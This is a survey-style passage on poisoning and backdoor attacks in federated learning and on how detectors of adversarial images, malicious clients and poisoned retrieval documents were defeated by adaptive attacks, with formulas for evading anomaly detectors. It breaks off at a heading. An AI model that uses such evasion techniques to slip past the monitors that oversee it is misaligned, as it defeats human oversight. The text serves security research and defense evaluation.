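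Two versions of the attack don't require the attacker to know the aggregation rule. They assume that any distance-based rule must allow for the differences among honest clients' updates. Min-Max chooses the largest γ that keeps the hostile update no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Min-Sum requires the sum of the hostile update's squared distances to the honest updates to be no greater than the largest such sum for an honest update, which is usually a stricter limit.

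The comparison of attacks on Bulyan used 50 clients, 10 of them hostile, which is within the number Bulyan tolerates in theory. The model, trained on CIFAR-10, reached 66.9% accuracy without an attack.

| Attack | Knowledge of the rule | Points lost, honest updates hidden | Points lost, honest updates visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Designed for Krum | 11.8 | 12.3 |
| Baruch and colleagues | None | 30.0 | 33.8 |
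| Min-Sum | None | 41.1 | 44.5 |
| Tailored to Bulyan | Full | 34.6 | 45.6 |

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr summarize their advance by comparing 11.8 and 30.0 for earlier attacks with 45.6 and 44.5 for their own, but only the attackers behind the second pair could see the honest updates. Their attacks still do more damage when all attackers have the same access to those updates. When the honest updates were hidden, the attack that did not know the aggregation rule, Bulyan, did more damage than the one tailored to it, so keeping the rule secret would not have helped the operator.

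The attacks were weaker when the server used only 10 of the 50 clients in each round. Many rounds then contained few hostile clients, and the greatest loss under the trimmed mean fell from 45.8 points to 14.0. Most of these experiments assumed that 20% of clients were hostile, a share that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr later judged unrealistic for large systems.

Fang and colleagues had also proposed a defense. The server computes the new model with and without each client's contribution, tests both versions on a small validation set, and removes the contributions that do the most harm. In their tests this fully stopped the attack on the trimmed mean, but Krum's error under attack fell only from 72% to 48% at best. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr later defeated a version of this defense by submitting enormous vectors. The robust rule used to compute both versions of the model discards such vectors,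 so removing any one of them appears to make no difference, and the hostile clients score about the same as the honest ones. Some of the vectors therefore get through, and in their experiments the model ended up doing no better than guessing.

### DnC and the attack built to defeat it

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr concluded that distance is the wrong thing to measure. Honest updates scatter in all directions, while hostile updates that do damage must share one. Their defense, divide-and-conquer or DnC, looks for that shared direction:

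1. The server picks a random subset of the model's coordinates, 10,000 in most of the tests, because the calculation would be too expensive on all of them.
2. It subtracts the average update from every update and finds the direction along which the results vary most (the top singular vector).
3. It scores each update by the square of its component along that direction.
4. It removes the highest-scoring updates, as many as there may be hostile clients, and averages the rest.

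The server can repeat this with other random subsets and keep only the updates that pass every time.

Shifts too small to detect in any one coordinate add up along a common direction. If the noise in different coordinates is independent, a shift of one σ in each of 10,000 coordinates moves an update 100σ along a direction in which honest updates vary by only about σ. In theory, DnC needs a much smaller shift. If a share ε of the updates is hostile and their average lies at least √(6/ε) · σ from the honest average, a cutoff along the direction in which the updates vary most puts more than 1 − ε of each group on the correct side. For ε = 0.2, the required distance is about 5.5σ. The result applies when honest clients draw their data from the same source.

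Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also built an attack against DnC. The attacker sees all honest updates, knows the algorithm but not the random coordinates, and searches for the largest γ at which DnC keeps every hostile update. On CIFAR-10, this attack reduced DnC's accuracy by 6.1 points, while the most resistant of the earlier rules lost 36.8 points to the attack tailored to it. The attack tailored to DnC was the most damaging one it faced on all four combinations of model and data with a common source. On one of them, it reduced accuracy by 6.3 points and the worst of the attacks designed for other purposes reduced it by 3.4, so a test without the tailored attack would have understated the loss by almost half.

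The attack still searched only over one scaling factor and a few fixed directions, so 6.1 points is the most damage found, and another attack might do more. DnC also failed on heterogeneous data. On FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters grouped by their 3,400 writers, Min-Sum reduced DnC's accuracy from 86.6% to 7.3% when the attacker could see the honest updates. When the attacker could not see them, the largest loss was 12.7 points. Honest updates from different writers already point in different directions, so the direction of greatest variation may be unrelated to the attack.

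### Backdoors in rare inputs

A backdoor is especially hard to notice if it affects inputs that almost nobody has. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, call these edge-case backdoors. The attacker picks inputs x whose probability P(x) is at most some small p but above zero, because inputs that could never occur are easier to recognize as foreign, and gives them any labels it likes. In separate experiments, the attacker labeled pictures of Southwest Airlines planes, which do not appear in CIFAR-10, as trucks, and positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

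Rare inputs help the attacker because a test set drawn from ordinary data contains few or none of them, so accuracy on that set does not show whether the model has a backdoor. Honest clients do not hold these inputs either, so their training does not correct the false labels. When Wang and colleagues gave honest clients some of the airline pictures with correct labels, the backdoor weakened but remained fairly strong even when those clients held half of the pictures.

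Wang and colleagues were responding to *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), which, by their account, found that limiting the size of updates and adding a little noise largely stopped model replacement. They built the size limit into the attacker's training, so that whenever the hostile model strays more than a distance δ from the current global model, the attacker moves it back to that distance and continues. With a carefully chosen δ and one attack every ten rounds, this version got past all five defenses they tried, including size limits, added noise, Krum and Multi-Krum. A weaker version, in which the attacker changes only its training data, generally failed against Krum and Multi-Krum because its updates were too large. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that their attacks defeat every defense.

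They also give theoretical reasons to expect that such backdoors exist and are hard to find. If a small change to an input, of size at most ε, can make the model give the attacker's answer, then a small change to the weights of one layer can make it give the same answer on the unchanged input, without changing its answers on the ordinary examples. The weight change is at most ε√k/ρ, where k is the number of backdoor inputs and ρ measures how distinct the examples look inside that layer. The proof requires a layer with at least as many units as there are examples, which is demanding for a large dataset.

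Two further results concern a defender who has the finished model and a description of how it should behave. The first is that deciding whether the model ever departs from that description is NP-hard, so no efficient method can succeed on every network unless P = NP. This is a worst-case result, and a search could still find many actual backdoors. The second constructs a network that differs from the intended function only in a tiny region of the input space. The functions are flat everywhere else, so gradients there can't guide a search toward that region.

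Rejecting unusual updates can exclude honest clients even when it stops the attacker. Wang and colleagues gave ten honest clients some of the airline pictures with correct labels and recorded whose updates Krum selected. Krum never selected any of the ten. In another test, one honest client held 588 correctly labeled pictures of planes from WOW, another airline missing from CIFAR-10. Krum blocked the backdoor, but it also rejected this client's updates, and the final model was poor at recognizing WOW's planes.

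## 2017–2022: Detectors of manipulated images and the rule of adaptive testing

Researchers in image recognition went through the same cycle of defense and attack, and the failures of their defenses made adaptive testing the standard for new ones. In this field, an adversarial example is an image x′ that looks like an ordinary image x but makes a neural network give the wrong label. The attacker usually finds x′ by computing the gradient of the network's error with respect to the pixels instead of the parameters, then changing the image in small steps that increase the error.

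The threat model normally limits the distance between x and x′. L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. L∞ distance is the largest change to any pixel. A common L∞ limit is 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a change that is hard to see.

By 2017 researchers had proposed many ways to make networks label manipulated images correctly, and most had failed. Several groups therefore tried to detect and reject the images instead, which seemed easier.

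### Ten detectors and the differences they measured

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. Three were neural networks trained to tell manipulated images from ordinary ones. Three used principal component analysis, which describes data by the directions in which it varies most. Two compared statistical distributions, and two checked whether blurring the image or randomly switching off parts of the classifier changed its output.

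Some of the differences these detectors measured came from the dataset. One detector relied on the finding that adversarial examples put unusual weight on the last principal components, along which ordinary images barely vary. Carlini and Wagner reproduced this on MNIST, but the difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. They traced the MNIST result to the border pixels, which are almost always zero because the makers of MNIST centered each digit in a larger frame. Standard attacks happened to change these pixels slightly, but an attacker can leave them unchanged.

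Another detector relied on adversarial examples looking unlike the training images in the network's last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, however, 80% of the time the manipulated image scored as more typical than the original.

Other differences came from the designers' choice of attacks. A detector that read the network's inner layers caught 99% of the images from two simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that was not designed to evade the detector, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of the manipulated images and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary ones.

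They then added the detector to the attacker's objective, much as Bagdasaryan and colleagues later did in federated learning. Their standard attack minimizes

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

where ℓ falls as the score of the label the attacker wants overtakes the others, and c sets the balance between the two terms. Suppose the network gives scores Z₁, …, Z_N to N labels, and the detector gives a score D that is positive for images it flags. Carlini and Wagner added one more label, "manipulated", with the score

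(D + 1) · max(Z₁, …, Z_N)

As long as the highest ordinary score is positive, the new label wins exactly when D is positive. The attacker can then run the standard attack on the combined network, and any image that gets the attacker's chosen label has fooled the original network and passed the detector.

The table shows four of the detectors. The last two columns give the average L2 change that a successful attack needed.

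| What the detector examined | Dataset | Attacks stopped when the attacker ignored the detector | Change needed, no detector | Change needed, detector in the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image, with a second network | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Inner layers, with a second network | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Disagreement when parts of the network are off | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
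| The answer after blurring | MNIST | 80% | 2.05 | No increase |

The third detector still caught 60% of the images in the first attempt to defeat it. Its score varied over several orders of magnitude, so no single value of c worked. Carlini and Wagner then changed the objective so that the attack had to fool many randomly thinned copies of the network at once, and it succeeded 98% of the time. A tester who had stopped after the first attempt would have reported a partly effective defense. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten they had not completely broken, because on CIFAR-10 the attacker had to make changes about five times as large, although these were still invisible.

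Keeping a detector's parameters secret helped little. Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of one detector on separate data, and 98% of the images they made to fool the copy also fooled the original.

### Defenses that hide the gradient

A defense can also look strong because it disrupts the attacker's search for adversarial examples without removing them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Their designers argued, without proofs, that the defenses withstood attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. The paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

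An attacker can work around each of these problems. If a step in the defense has no usable gradient, the attacker runs the real defense to compute the network's output but uses a smooth approximation of that step to compute the gradient. If the defense is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If the gradient vanishes or explodes in a long computation, the attacker rewrites the problem in variables that avoid it.

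One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. This code changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Its designers reported 50% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images at an L∞ distance of 0.031 (about 8 of the 255 brightness steps), and 80% when they combined it with adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples generated along the way. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding to reduce these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training alone kept 47% in their tests, so adding the encoding had weakened the network.

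In the designers' own results, images made to fool a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while their attack with full access cut it only to 80%. An attacker with more information should do at least as well, so the full-access attack must have been failing for some technical reason.

Two of the defenses, including adversarial training, did not rely on hidden gradients. Athalye and colleagues could not push the accuracy of either below what its designers had claimed. Both claims were modest compared with those made for the other defenses.

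### The guidelines of 2019

Carlini and colleagues turned this experience into rules for testing. They argue that running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough, because other researchers tuned those attacks against other defenses. Testers should make a serious attempt to break their own defense by working out why a known attack fails, then changing it or designing a new one.

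Several of the recommended checks can reveal a broken attack. Attacks should succeed more often when they are allowed to change the image more, and very large changes should reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. Multi-step attacks should beat single-step ones, and attacks that use gradients should usually beat those that don't. If any of these patterns is missing, the attack's low success rate is probably due to a fault in the test.

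Because robustness depends on the worst result for each image, testers should also combine attacks image by image. Suppose one attack fools the network on the first 50 of 100 images and a second fools it on the other 50. Each attack alone leaves the network with 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image reduces it to 0%. For defenses that reject inputs, Carlini and colleagues ask for the full curve of detection rate against false positive rate. Carlini and Wagner had suggested reporting at least the share of manipulated images caught at a false positive rate of 1%. In the 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues also recommend publishing code and trained models, which the designers of seven of the ten detectors had not done.

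In their guidelines, Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in 2017 only to show that some detectors failed even against it. According to the guidelines, both regret not making that purpose clear and discourage others from citing their paper to support such tests.

The guidelines come with a warning against following them mechanically. An ineffective defense could pass every check, and some of the strongest defenses known in 2019 did not meet them all.

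### Adaptive tests that were too weak

The share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to about a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defenses from major conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what had been claimed. Most of the designers had run attacks they considered adaptive, but they had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without working out what the new defense required.

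One of the thirteen, *The Odds are Odd* (Roth and colleagues, 2019), is a detector that adds random noise to an image and measures how much the network's preference for its chosen label drops. Ordinary images usually keep their label by a similar margin. Adversarial examples from standard attacks either have abnormally high confidence, which noise reduces sharply, or lie so close to the boundary between two labels that noise changes their label. Tramèr and colleagues avoided both signs of manipulation by choosing an ordinary image of another class and changing the pixels of the manipulated image until the network gave each label nearly the same score for both images. This attack reduced the detection rate from the 71.4% Roth and colleagues had claimed to 17%, and averaging over the noise reduced it to zero, below the false positive rate.

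Another defense used a separate detector for each label. Tramèr and colleagues at first thought that its designers had done everything right and that it would hold. The designers' adaptive attack tried to raise the score of any detector for a wrong label, but only the detector for the label the network chose could reject the image. The attack therefore used part of the limited change it could make to the image on detectors that did not matter. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong label at a time, attacked only its detector, and kept the best result. At a false positive rate of 5%, accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

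To test their detector, a third group of designers had built an attack with four competing terms in its objective. Tramèr and colleagues defeated the detector with a much simpler search. They made an adversarial example with high confidence, drew a straight line from it to the original image, and searched the line for a point that passed both of the detector's tests. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%, and the detector flagged nothing.

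In 2020, before language models could write and test attack code, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that testers have to design adaptive attacks by hand for each defense. AutoAttack, a leading automated tool of the time, covered four of the thirteen defenses and only partly succeeded on two that they broke completely. They also argued that for any fixed attack, someone can build a weak defense that happens to stop it, an argument that does not depend on the tools available.

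### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

After these repeated failures, Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detection is, in one sense, no easier than correct labeling. A detector here is a network that either labels an image or rejects it. It is robust on an image x up to distance ε if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every image within ε of x.

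From such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to ε/2. Given an image x′, the classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on x′. If the detector gives a label, the classifier returns that label.
2. If the detector rejects x′, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. If there is none, it guesses.

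Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to get x′. If the detector accepts x′, its label is correct, because x′ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x′, the search must succeed, because the detector accepts x, which is within ε/2 of x′. The search may find a different image, but by the triangle inequality that image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label is also correct. The classifier is therefore robust on every image where the detector was. A similar construction turns a classifier robust up to ε/2 into a detector robust up to ε. The argument resembles a standard result about error-correcting codes, which can correct about half as many errors as they can detect.

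The classifier is impractical because searching every image within ε/2 is infeasible for a neural network. Tramèr argues that a strong detector would still be a surprise, because the construction needs no additional training data and the evidence at the time suggested that a shortage of data limited robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power did. Tramèr allows that someone might yet find a way to use computing power to gain robustness, in which case a claim to have built a strong detector could be true.

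The result gives a quick check on published claims. A detector's robust accuracy is at least 100% minus its false positive rate, its miss rate and its ordinary error rate. A reader can compare this figure with the robust accuracy of the best known classifier at half the distance. Miller and colleagues (2019) claimed 75% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 detector at an L2 distance of 2.9, while the best classifier at 1.45 reached 30%. Of the 14 detectors Tramèr examined, 12 implied a classifier far better than any then known. Most of their designers had tested only fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered all attacks.

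Passing the check is weak evidence that a detector works. *The Odds are Odd* was one of the two detectors that passed, with an implied accuracy of 66%, below the best classifier's 79%, but Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to zero. The proof also requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, and the usual measure for stickers and other patches on an image does not. The proof does not depend on Tramèr's figures for the best classifiers, but anyone applying the check in 2026 should replace them with current ones.

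### The same mistake with graphs

Researchers on graph neural networks, which classify items by their links to other items, repeated the mistake several years later. Attackers of these networks add or remove links. In a 2022 conference paper, *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues surveyed 49 defenses and found that almost none of the designers had used adaptive attacks. They chose seven popular defenses before running any experiments and designed attacks for each. Measured robustness fell by about 40% on average, and almost half of the defenses did worse than an undefended network.

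One of the seven, SVD-GCN, removes fine detail from the graph before classifying, because a well-known attack had mostly altered that detail. Mujkanovic and colleagues scored each model on a scale where 0 means no better than ignoring the links and 1 means perfect accuracy. When they altered one of the test graphs after training, SVD-GCN scored at least 0.25 against the strongest attacks designed for the undefended network and the six other defenses. The undefended network scored 0.21 against the attack designed for it, so SVD-GCN appeared to be an improvement. But SVD-GCN scored 0.02 against an adaptive attack designed for it. The first working version of that attack took about three days to develop.

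The pattern continued in 2026 with chatbots that look up documents. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that its three-stage defense cut the success rate of a known document-poisoning attack from 79% to 1%, but that an attacker who adapted the documents' formatting succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% with no defense.

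## 2020–2026: Detectors of malicious clients

The aggregation rules of 2017 and 2018 are applied to each round separately. They limit the effect of a hostile update but do not identify the client that sent it, so that client can attack again in the next round. From 2020 on, several groups built detectors that identify hostile clients so that the server can drop their updates or expel them. If this works, the server can use nearly all the honest updates. *FLDetector* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) adds that such a detector need not be perfect, because a robust rule such as the median can cope with the few hostile clients that the detector misses.

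A detector needs a standard for what an honest update looks like. Researchers have taken that standard from a model trained on harmless updates, from a small dataset that the server trusts, and from each client's own past behavior.

### Updates that a trained model cannot rebuild

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from that code. The server trains a model on clean data of its own, records the updates this produces, and trains the autoencoder on them. The autoencoder becomes good at rebuilding updates of that kind and should do badly on others. The score of client i is its reconstruction error rᵢ, which measures how far the rebuilt update is from the original. In each round the server sets the threshold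 at the average error,

T = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

and discards every update with a larger error.

Li and colleagues argue that attackers cannot learn this threshold in advance, because it depends on updates the server has not yet received. That is true of the exact value, but attackers don't need it. An attacker who knows the method can train honestly on its own devices, train a similar autoencoder on the resulting updates, and add the reconstruction error to its training objective, much as Bagdasaryan and colleagues did with distance. Carlini and Wagner had shown with image detectors that the copy need not be exact.

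Hostile clients can also move the threshold, because it is the average of all clients' errors, including theirs. Suppose eight honest clients each have an error of 1 and two hostile clients have errors of 8 and 92. The threshold is then (8 + 8 + 92) / 10 = 10.8. The server discards the update with an error of 92 but accepts the one with an error of 8, which is eight times the honest value. When nobody attacks, the server still discards honest updates, because some errors are above the average unless all are equal. If the errors are spread symmetrically around the average, it discards about half of the updates in every round.

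Li and colleagues tested the detector against updates with reversed signs, updates with added noise, and a backdoor, none of them adaptive. Zhang and colleagues later used a version of the detector as a baseline and gave it a strong advantage, a clean dataset identical to all the clients' data combined. On FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset grouped by writer, the detector missed 99% of the hostile clients using Fang and colleagues' optimized attack when the server used plain averaging, and 62% to 71% when it used a robust rule. The detector did better against the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, missing 11% to 29% of the hostile clients. These figures come from a rival group's implementation, but the attacks were not designed for an autoencoder either.

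### FLTrust and the server's own data

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the server a small clean dataset, usually of 100 examples. In each round the server trains on these examples and obtains an update of its own, g₀. It then gives each client's update gᵢ a trust score,

TSᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀))

where the cosine is 1 if the two updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The server rescales every update to the length of g₀ and averages them with the trust scores as weights.

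An update 30 degrees away from g₀ gets a weight of 0.87, one 80 degrees away gets 0.17, and one more than 90 degrees away gets zero. An attacker therefore loses influence as its update turns away from the server's direction, and rescaling prevents it from compensating with a longer vector. The method needs both the cutoff at zero and the rescaling. On a heterogeneous version of MNIST, the full method kept the error at 5% to 6% under every attack. Without the cutoff, the error reached 90% or more, and without rescaling, a scaled-up backdoor update raised it to 94%.

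FLTrust does not assume an honest majority. Cao and colleagues prove that, with any number of hostile clients, the learned parameters end up within a bounded distance of the best ones. The proof assumes that the error function is strongly convex and that the clients' data and the trusted data come from the same distribution. The bound grows roughly with √(d/m), where d is the number of parameters and m the number of trusted examples. For a million parameters and 100 examples, that factor is 100.

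Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust against flipped labels, Fang and colleagues' attacks on Krum and on the trimmed mean, a scaled backdoor, and an adaptive attack of their own. For the adaptive attack, they inserted FLTrust's formula into Fang and colleagues' optimization problem and let the attacker see everything. The search starts from the attack on the trimmed mean and improves each hostile update in 100 small steps, each along a single random direction. With 20% of clients hostile, FLTrust's error was at most 4 percentage points higher than plain averaging's error without an attack.

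On all six datasets, though, the adaptive attack caused the same error, to the nearest percentage point, as the attack it started from. This could mean that the starting attack could not be improved against FLTrust, or that searching 100 random directions was too little for networks with more than 100,000 parameters. The search did work against a weakened variant of FLTrust that added the server's own update to the average, where it raised the error from 10% to 94%.

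The adaptive attack also succeeded when the trusted dataset was skewed. Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, has ten classes, so each makes up about 10% of a representative sample. When 60% of the trusted examples came from one class, the attack on the trimmed mean raised the error to 21%, while the adaptive attack raised it to 90%, the same as guessing. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive attack raised the error to 68%. A milder skew of 40% from one class did much less harm. FLTrust's security therefore depends on how well a few examples represent data that the server is not supposed to see.

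### FLDetector and each client's history

Zhang and colleagues wanted a detector that needs no trusted data. They reasoned that an honest client's gradient changes predictably when the shared model changes, while an attacker invents its updates and so breaks the pattern. Let gᵢ(t) be client i's update in round t and w(t) the shared model. The predicted update is

ĝᵢ(t) = gᵢ(t−1) + H · (w(t) − w(t−1))

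where H approximates the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change. The server estimates a single H for all clients from the last ten rounds. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It measures the distance between each client's predicted and actual updates, and divides it by the sum of these distances over all clients.
2. It averages the result over ten rounds to get the client's suspicion score.
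3. It uses a statistical test to decide whether the scores form more than one group. If they don't, it flags nobody.
4. If they do, it splits the clients into two groups, expels the group with the higher average score, and restarts training.

The designers tested FLDetector with 28% of clients hostile, using four attacks: Fang and colleagues' attack, a scaled backdoor, a backdoor whose trigger the hostile clients split among themselves, and the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. On FEMNIST, the detector caught every hostile client under all four attacks and all four aggregation rules, and wrongly flagged 0% to 20% of honest ones. On CIFAR-10, Fang and colleagues' attack cut the accuracy of the model trained with median aggregation from 65.8% to 27.8%, and FLDetector restored it to 65.9%.

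The accompanying theorem covers only the case where a hostile client sends the exact negative of its true update in every round, all clients draw on the same data source, and the server uses plain averaging. In that case, the hostile client has a higher expected score than an honest one.

Zhang and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack, in which a hostile client minimizes

λ · L_attack + (1 − λ) · ‖gᵢ − ĝᵢ‖

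so that it pursues its goal while staying near its own predicted update. They concluded that FLDetector withstands this. The results they plotted come from one combination, the scaled backdoor on CIFAR-10 with the median, for values of λ between 0.2 and 1.

### FLDetector in other hands

*Decoding FL Defenses*, which Momin Khan and four colleagues posted in February 2025, tested FLDetector again. Two of the colleagues, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, had designed the Min-Max attack. The group first made the data slightly harder by perturbing images or labels. FLDetector made no errors on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, so a designer who ran only these tests could have reported a perfect detector.

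On FEMNIST, the detector missed every hostile client and flagged no honest one, as would happen if the test in step 3 found only one group. Zhang and colleagues had reported no misses on the same dataset. The disturbed data may explain part of the difference, and the share of hostile clients was also lower, at 20% instead of 28%.

Khan and colleagues then built an attack around the detector's formula. A hostile client computes its own prediction and sends

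gᵢ(t) = gᵢ(t−1) + H · (w(t) − w(t−1)) + P

The server predicts everything in this expression except P, so the distance between the client's update and the server's prediction is about the length of P. The attacker sets that length to the average distance between predicted and actual updates across all clients, and points P in a harmful direction. For example, if the updates of three honest clients differ from their predicted values by 2, 4 and 6, the attacker gives P a length of 4. The honest client with a distance of 6 then looks more suspicious than the attacker.

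The attack was run with 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of clients malicious, and the ranges below cover all four shares. In FedSGD, clients send one gradient per round, while in FedAvg they train for several steps before sending an update.

| Dataset | FedSGD: honest clients flagged | FedSGD: hostile clients missed | FedAvg: honest clients flagged | FedAvg: hostile clients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 39–48% | 80–100% | 1–2% | 100% |
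| Fashion-MNIST | 52–62% | 30–60% | 0–6% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 21–37% | 0–35% | 13–23% | 67–100% |
| FEMNIST | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

On MNIST with FedAvg, the false negative rate rose from 0 in the first test to 1 at every share of hostile clients. With FedSGD on MNIST, the detector helped the attacker. When 20 of the 100 clients were hostile, it expelled 36 of the 80 honest clients and none of the hostile ones, which raised the hostile share from 20% to 31%.

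On CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, FLDetector caught every hostile client when they made up 5% or 10% of the total, and about two thirds of them at higher shares. At 20%, expelling the flagged clients would have cut the hostile share to about 11%, but would also have removed 28 honest clients. With FedAvg, it missed at least two thirds of the hostile clients at every share. FedAvg may have been harder because the prediction formula describes how a single gradient changes, so it fits an update from several training steps less well.

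On FEMNIST, FLDetector had already missed every hostile client before the adaptive attack was tried, so its failure under that attack adds no new evidence. Khan and colleagues attribute the failure to varied honest data. FEMNIST's clients are real people with different handwriting, so their updates lie farther apart than those on MNIST, and a hostile update blends in more easily. FLDetector compares each client with its own past and not directly with other clients, so varied data probably affect it through H. The server uses the same H for every client, and H will predict badly for a client whose data differ from the average. Large prediction errors among honest clients then hide large deviations by hostile ones.

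A high miss rate does not by itself measure harm, because a hostile client that behaved honestly would also escape detection. The table does not report how much the attack lowered the model's accuracy. Khan and colleagues come closest to measuring this in their tests of FedRecover, a method for repairing a poisoned model after a detector has removed the hostile clients. On FEMNIST, a model that reached 82% accuracy without an attack recovered to only 67% when they assumed that the detector missed 30% of hostile clients and expelled 30% of honest ones.

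Other work supports the explanation that detectors fail because clients' data varies. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that FLDetector often failed to identify malicious clients when the clients' data differed. It proposes tracing them after an attack is discovered, starting from an input that the model got wrong. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that detectors often flag honest clients, especially when some attackers plant backdoors while others try to reduce accuracy. It proposes SafeFL, which detects malicious clients using a dataset generated during training.

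Even without an attack, FLDetector is limited in practice because it needs a series of recent updates from each client. A phone that takes part in only a few rounds out of thousands never supplies one, so the method suits small groups of organizations that participate in every round.

### How fifty defenses were tested

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 defenses and found that about 40% relied on simple attacks for testing. They also report that around 30% were tested only on MNIST, but this is probably too high, because their table lists MNIST as the sole dataset for just 7 of the 50 (14%). The 30% figure looks like MNIST's share of all dataset uses. The table also omits some attacks, including the adaptive ones in the FLTrust and FLDetector papers, so its counts are approximate.

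Testing only on MNIST can make a defense such as the trimmed mean look more robust than it is, because the task is easy. With 20% of clients hostile, Fang and colleagues' attack lowered the accuracy of a model trained with FedAvg and the trimmed mean by less than 1% on MNIST, but by as much as 50% on CIFAR-10.

About half of the surveyed works gave all clients data from the same distribution. Even when designers varied the data, their method could make the test easier. One common method, which Fang and colleagues introduced, sorts clients into groups and gives each group extra examples of one class. Clients within a group then hold very similar data, and all clients hold about the same amount. Another method draws each client's mixture of classes separately from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces uneven amounts and missing classes, as in real datasets. In the most varied setting on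 Fashion-MNIST, Fang and colleagues' attack left the trimmed mean with 75% accuracy under the first method and 59% under the second. FLTrust and FLDetector both used the first method for most of their datasets.

### Attacks that tune themselves

An adaptive test can fail because the tester tuned it badly. Krauß, König and colleagues, in *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, a paper from the 2024 NDSS security conference, found that defense papers had no common definition of an adaptive attacker. Most used Bagdasaryan and colleagues' objective, with a fixed balance α between the attacker's own loss, L_class, and the anomaly score, L_ano. Dividing that objective by α gives

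L_class + ((1 − α)/α) · L_ano

so the attacker pays a fixed price for looking abnormal. If the price is too low, the detector catches the update, and if it is too high, the backdoor never forms. The tester has to find a good value by trial and error, and a single value may not suit the whole of training. The adaptive attack in the FLDetector paper has the same form, with λ in place of α.

Krauß and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty weight with constraints. Their method, AutoAdapt, minimizes the attacker's loss while keeping every quantity the detector measures within the range of values from honest clients. It uses the augmented Lagrangian, a standard optimization technique that gives each constraint its own penalty weight. During training, the weight rises while the measurement is out of range and falls once it is inside. The attacker can therefore satisfy a detector that checks several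 quantities at once, and can use the whole permitted range instead of aiming for one target value. Krauß and colleagues report that AutoAdapt evaded a selection of defenses and made testing 15 times faster.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, attacked a newer group of defenses, including FLDetector. One of the others, FLAME, shortens long updates and discards those that point away from the majority. Another, MDAM, has clients send running averages of their gradients and keeps the set of these that lie closest together. Yang and colleagues start from a backdoored update p and move it toward an average honest update b:

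c = p + γ(b − p)

At γ = 0 the attacker sends the full backdoor, and at γ = 1 it sends an honest update. The attacker looks for the update that keeps as much of the backdoor as possible within the distance limit used in Min-Max. For FLAME, the attacker uses angles instead of distances.

Yang and colleagues tailored versions of the attack to FLAME and MDAM, but not to FLDetector. Against FLDetector, the attackers knew neither the detection method nor the honest clients' updates and worked only from data on their own devices, yet Yang and colleagues still found the attack highly effective. By contrast, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's 2021 attack on accuracy, one of the strongest then available, failed completely against FLAME, MDAM and FLDetector, so all three defenses would have passed a test that relied on it.

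## 2021–2026: What can be proved and what happens at realistic attacker numbers

By 2024, FLDetector was one of many defenses that had failed against attacks designed specifically for them. Two bodies of work suggest that not every defense must fail. Theorists have proved limits on the damage that any attack can do, including attacks not yet invented. Other researchers have asked how many clients a real attacker could control, and found that at such numbers a defense that needs very little computation largely protects a model's accuracy.

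### Biases that accumulate

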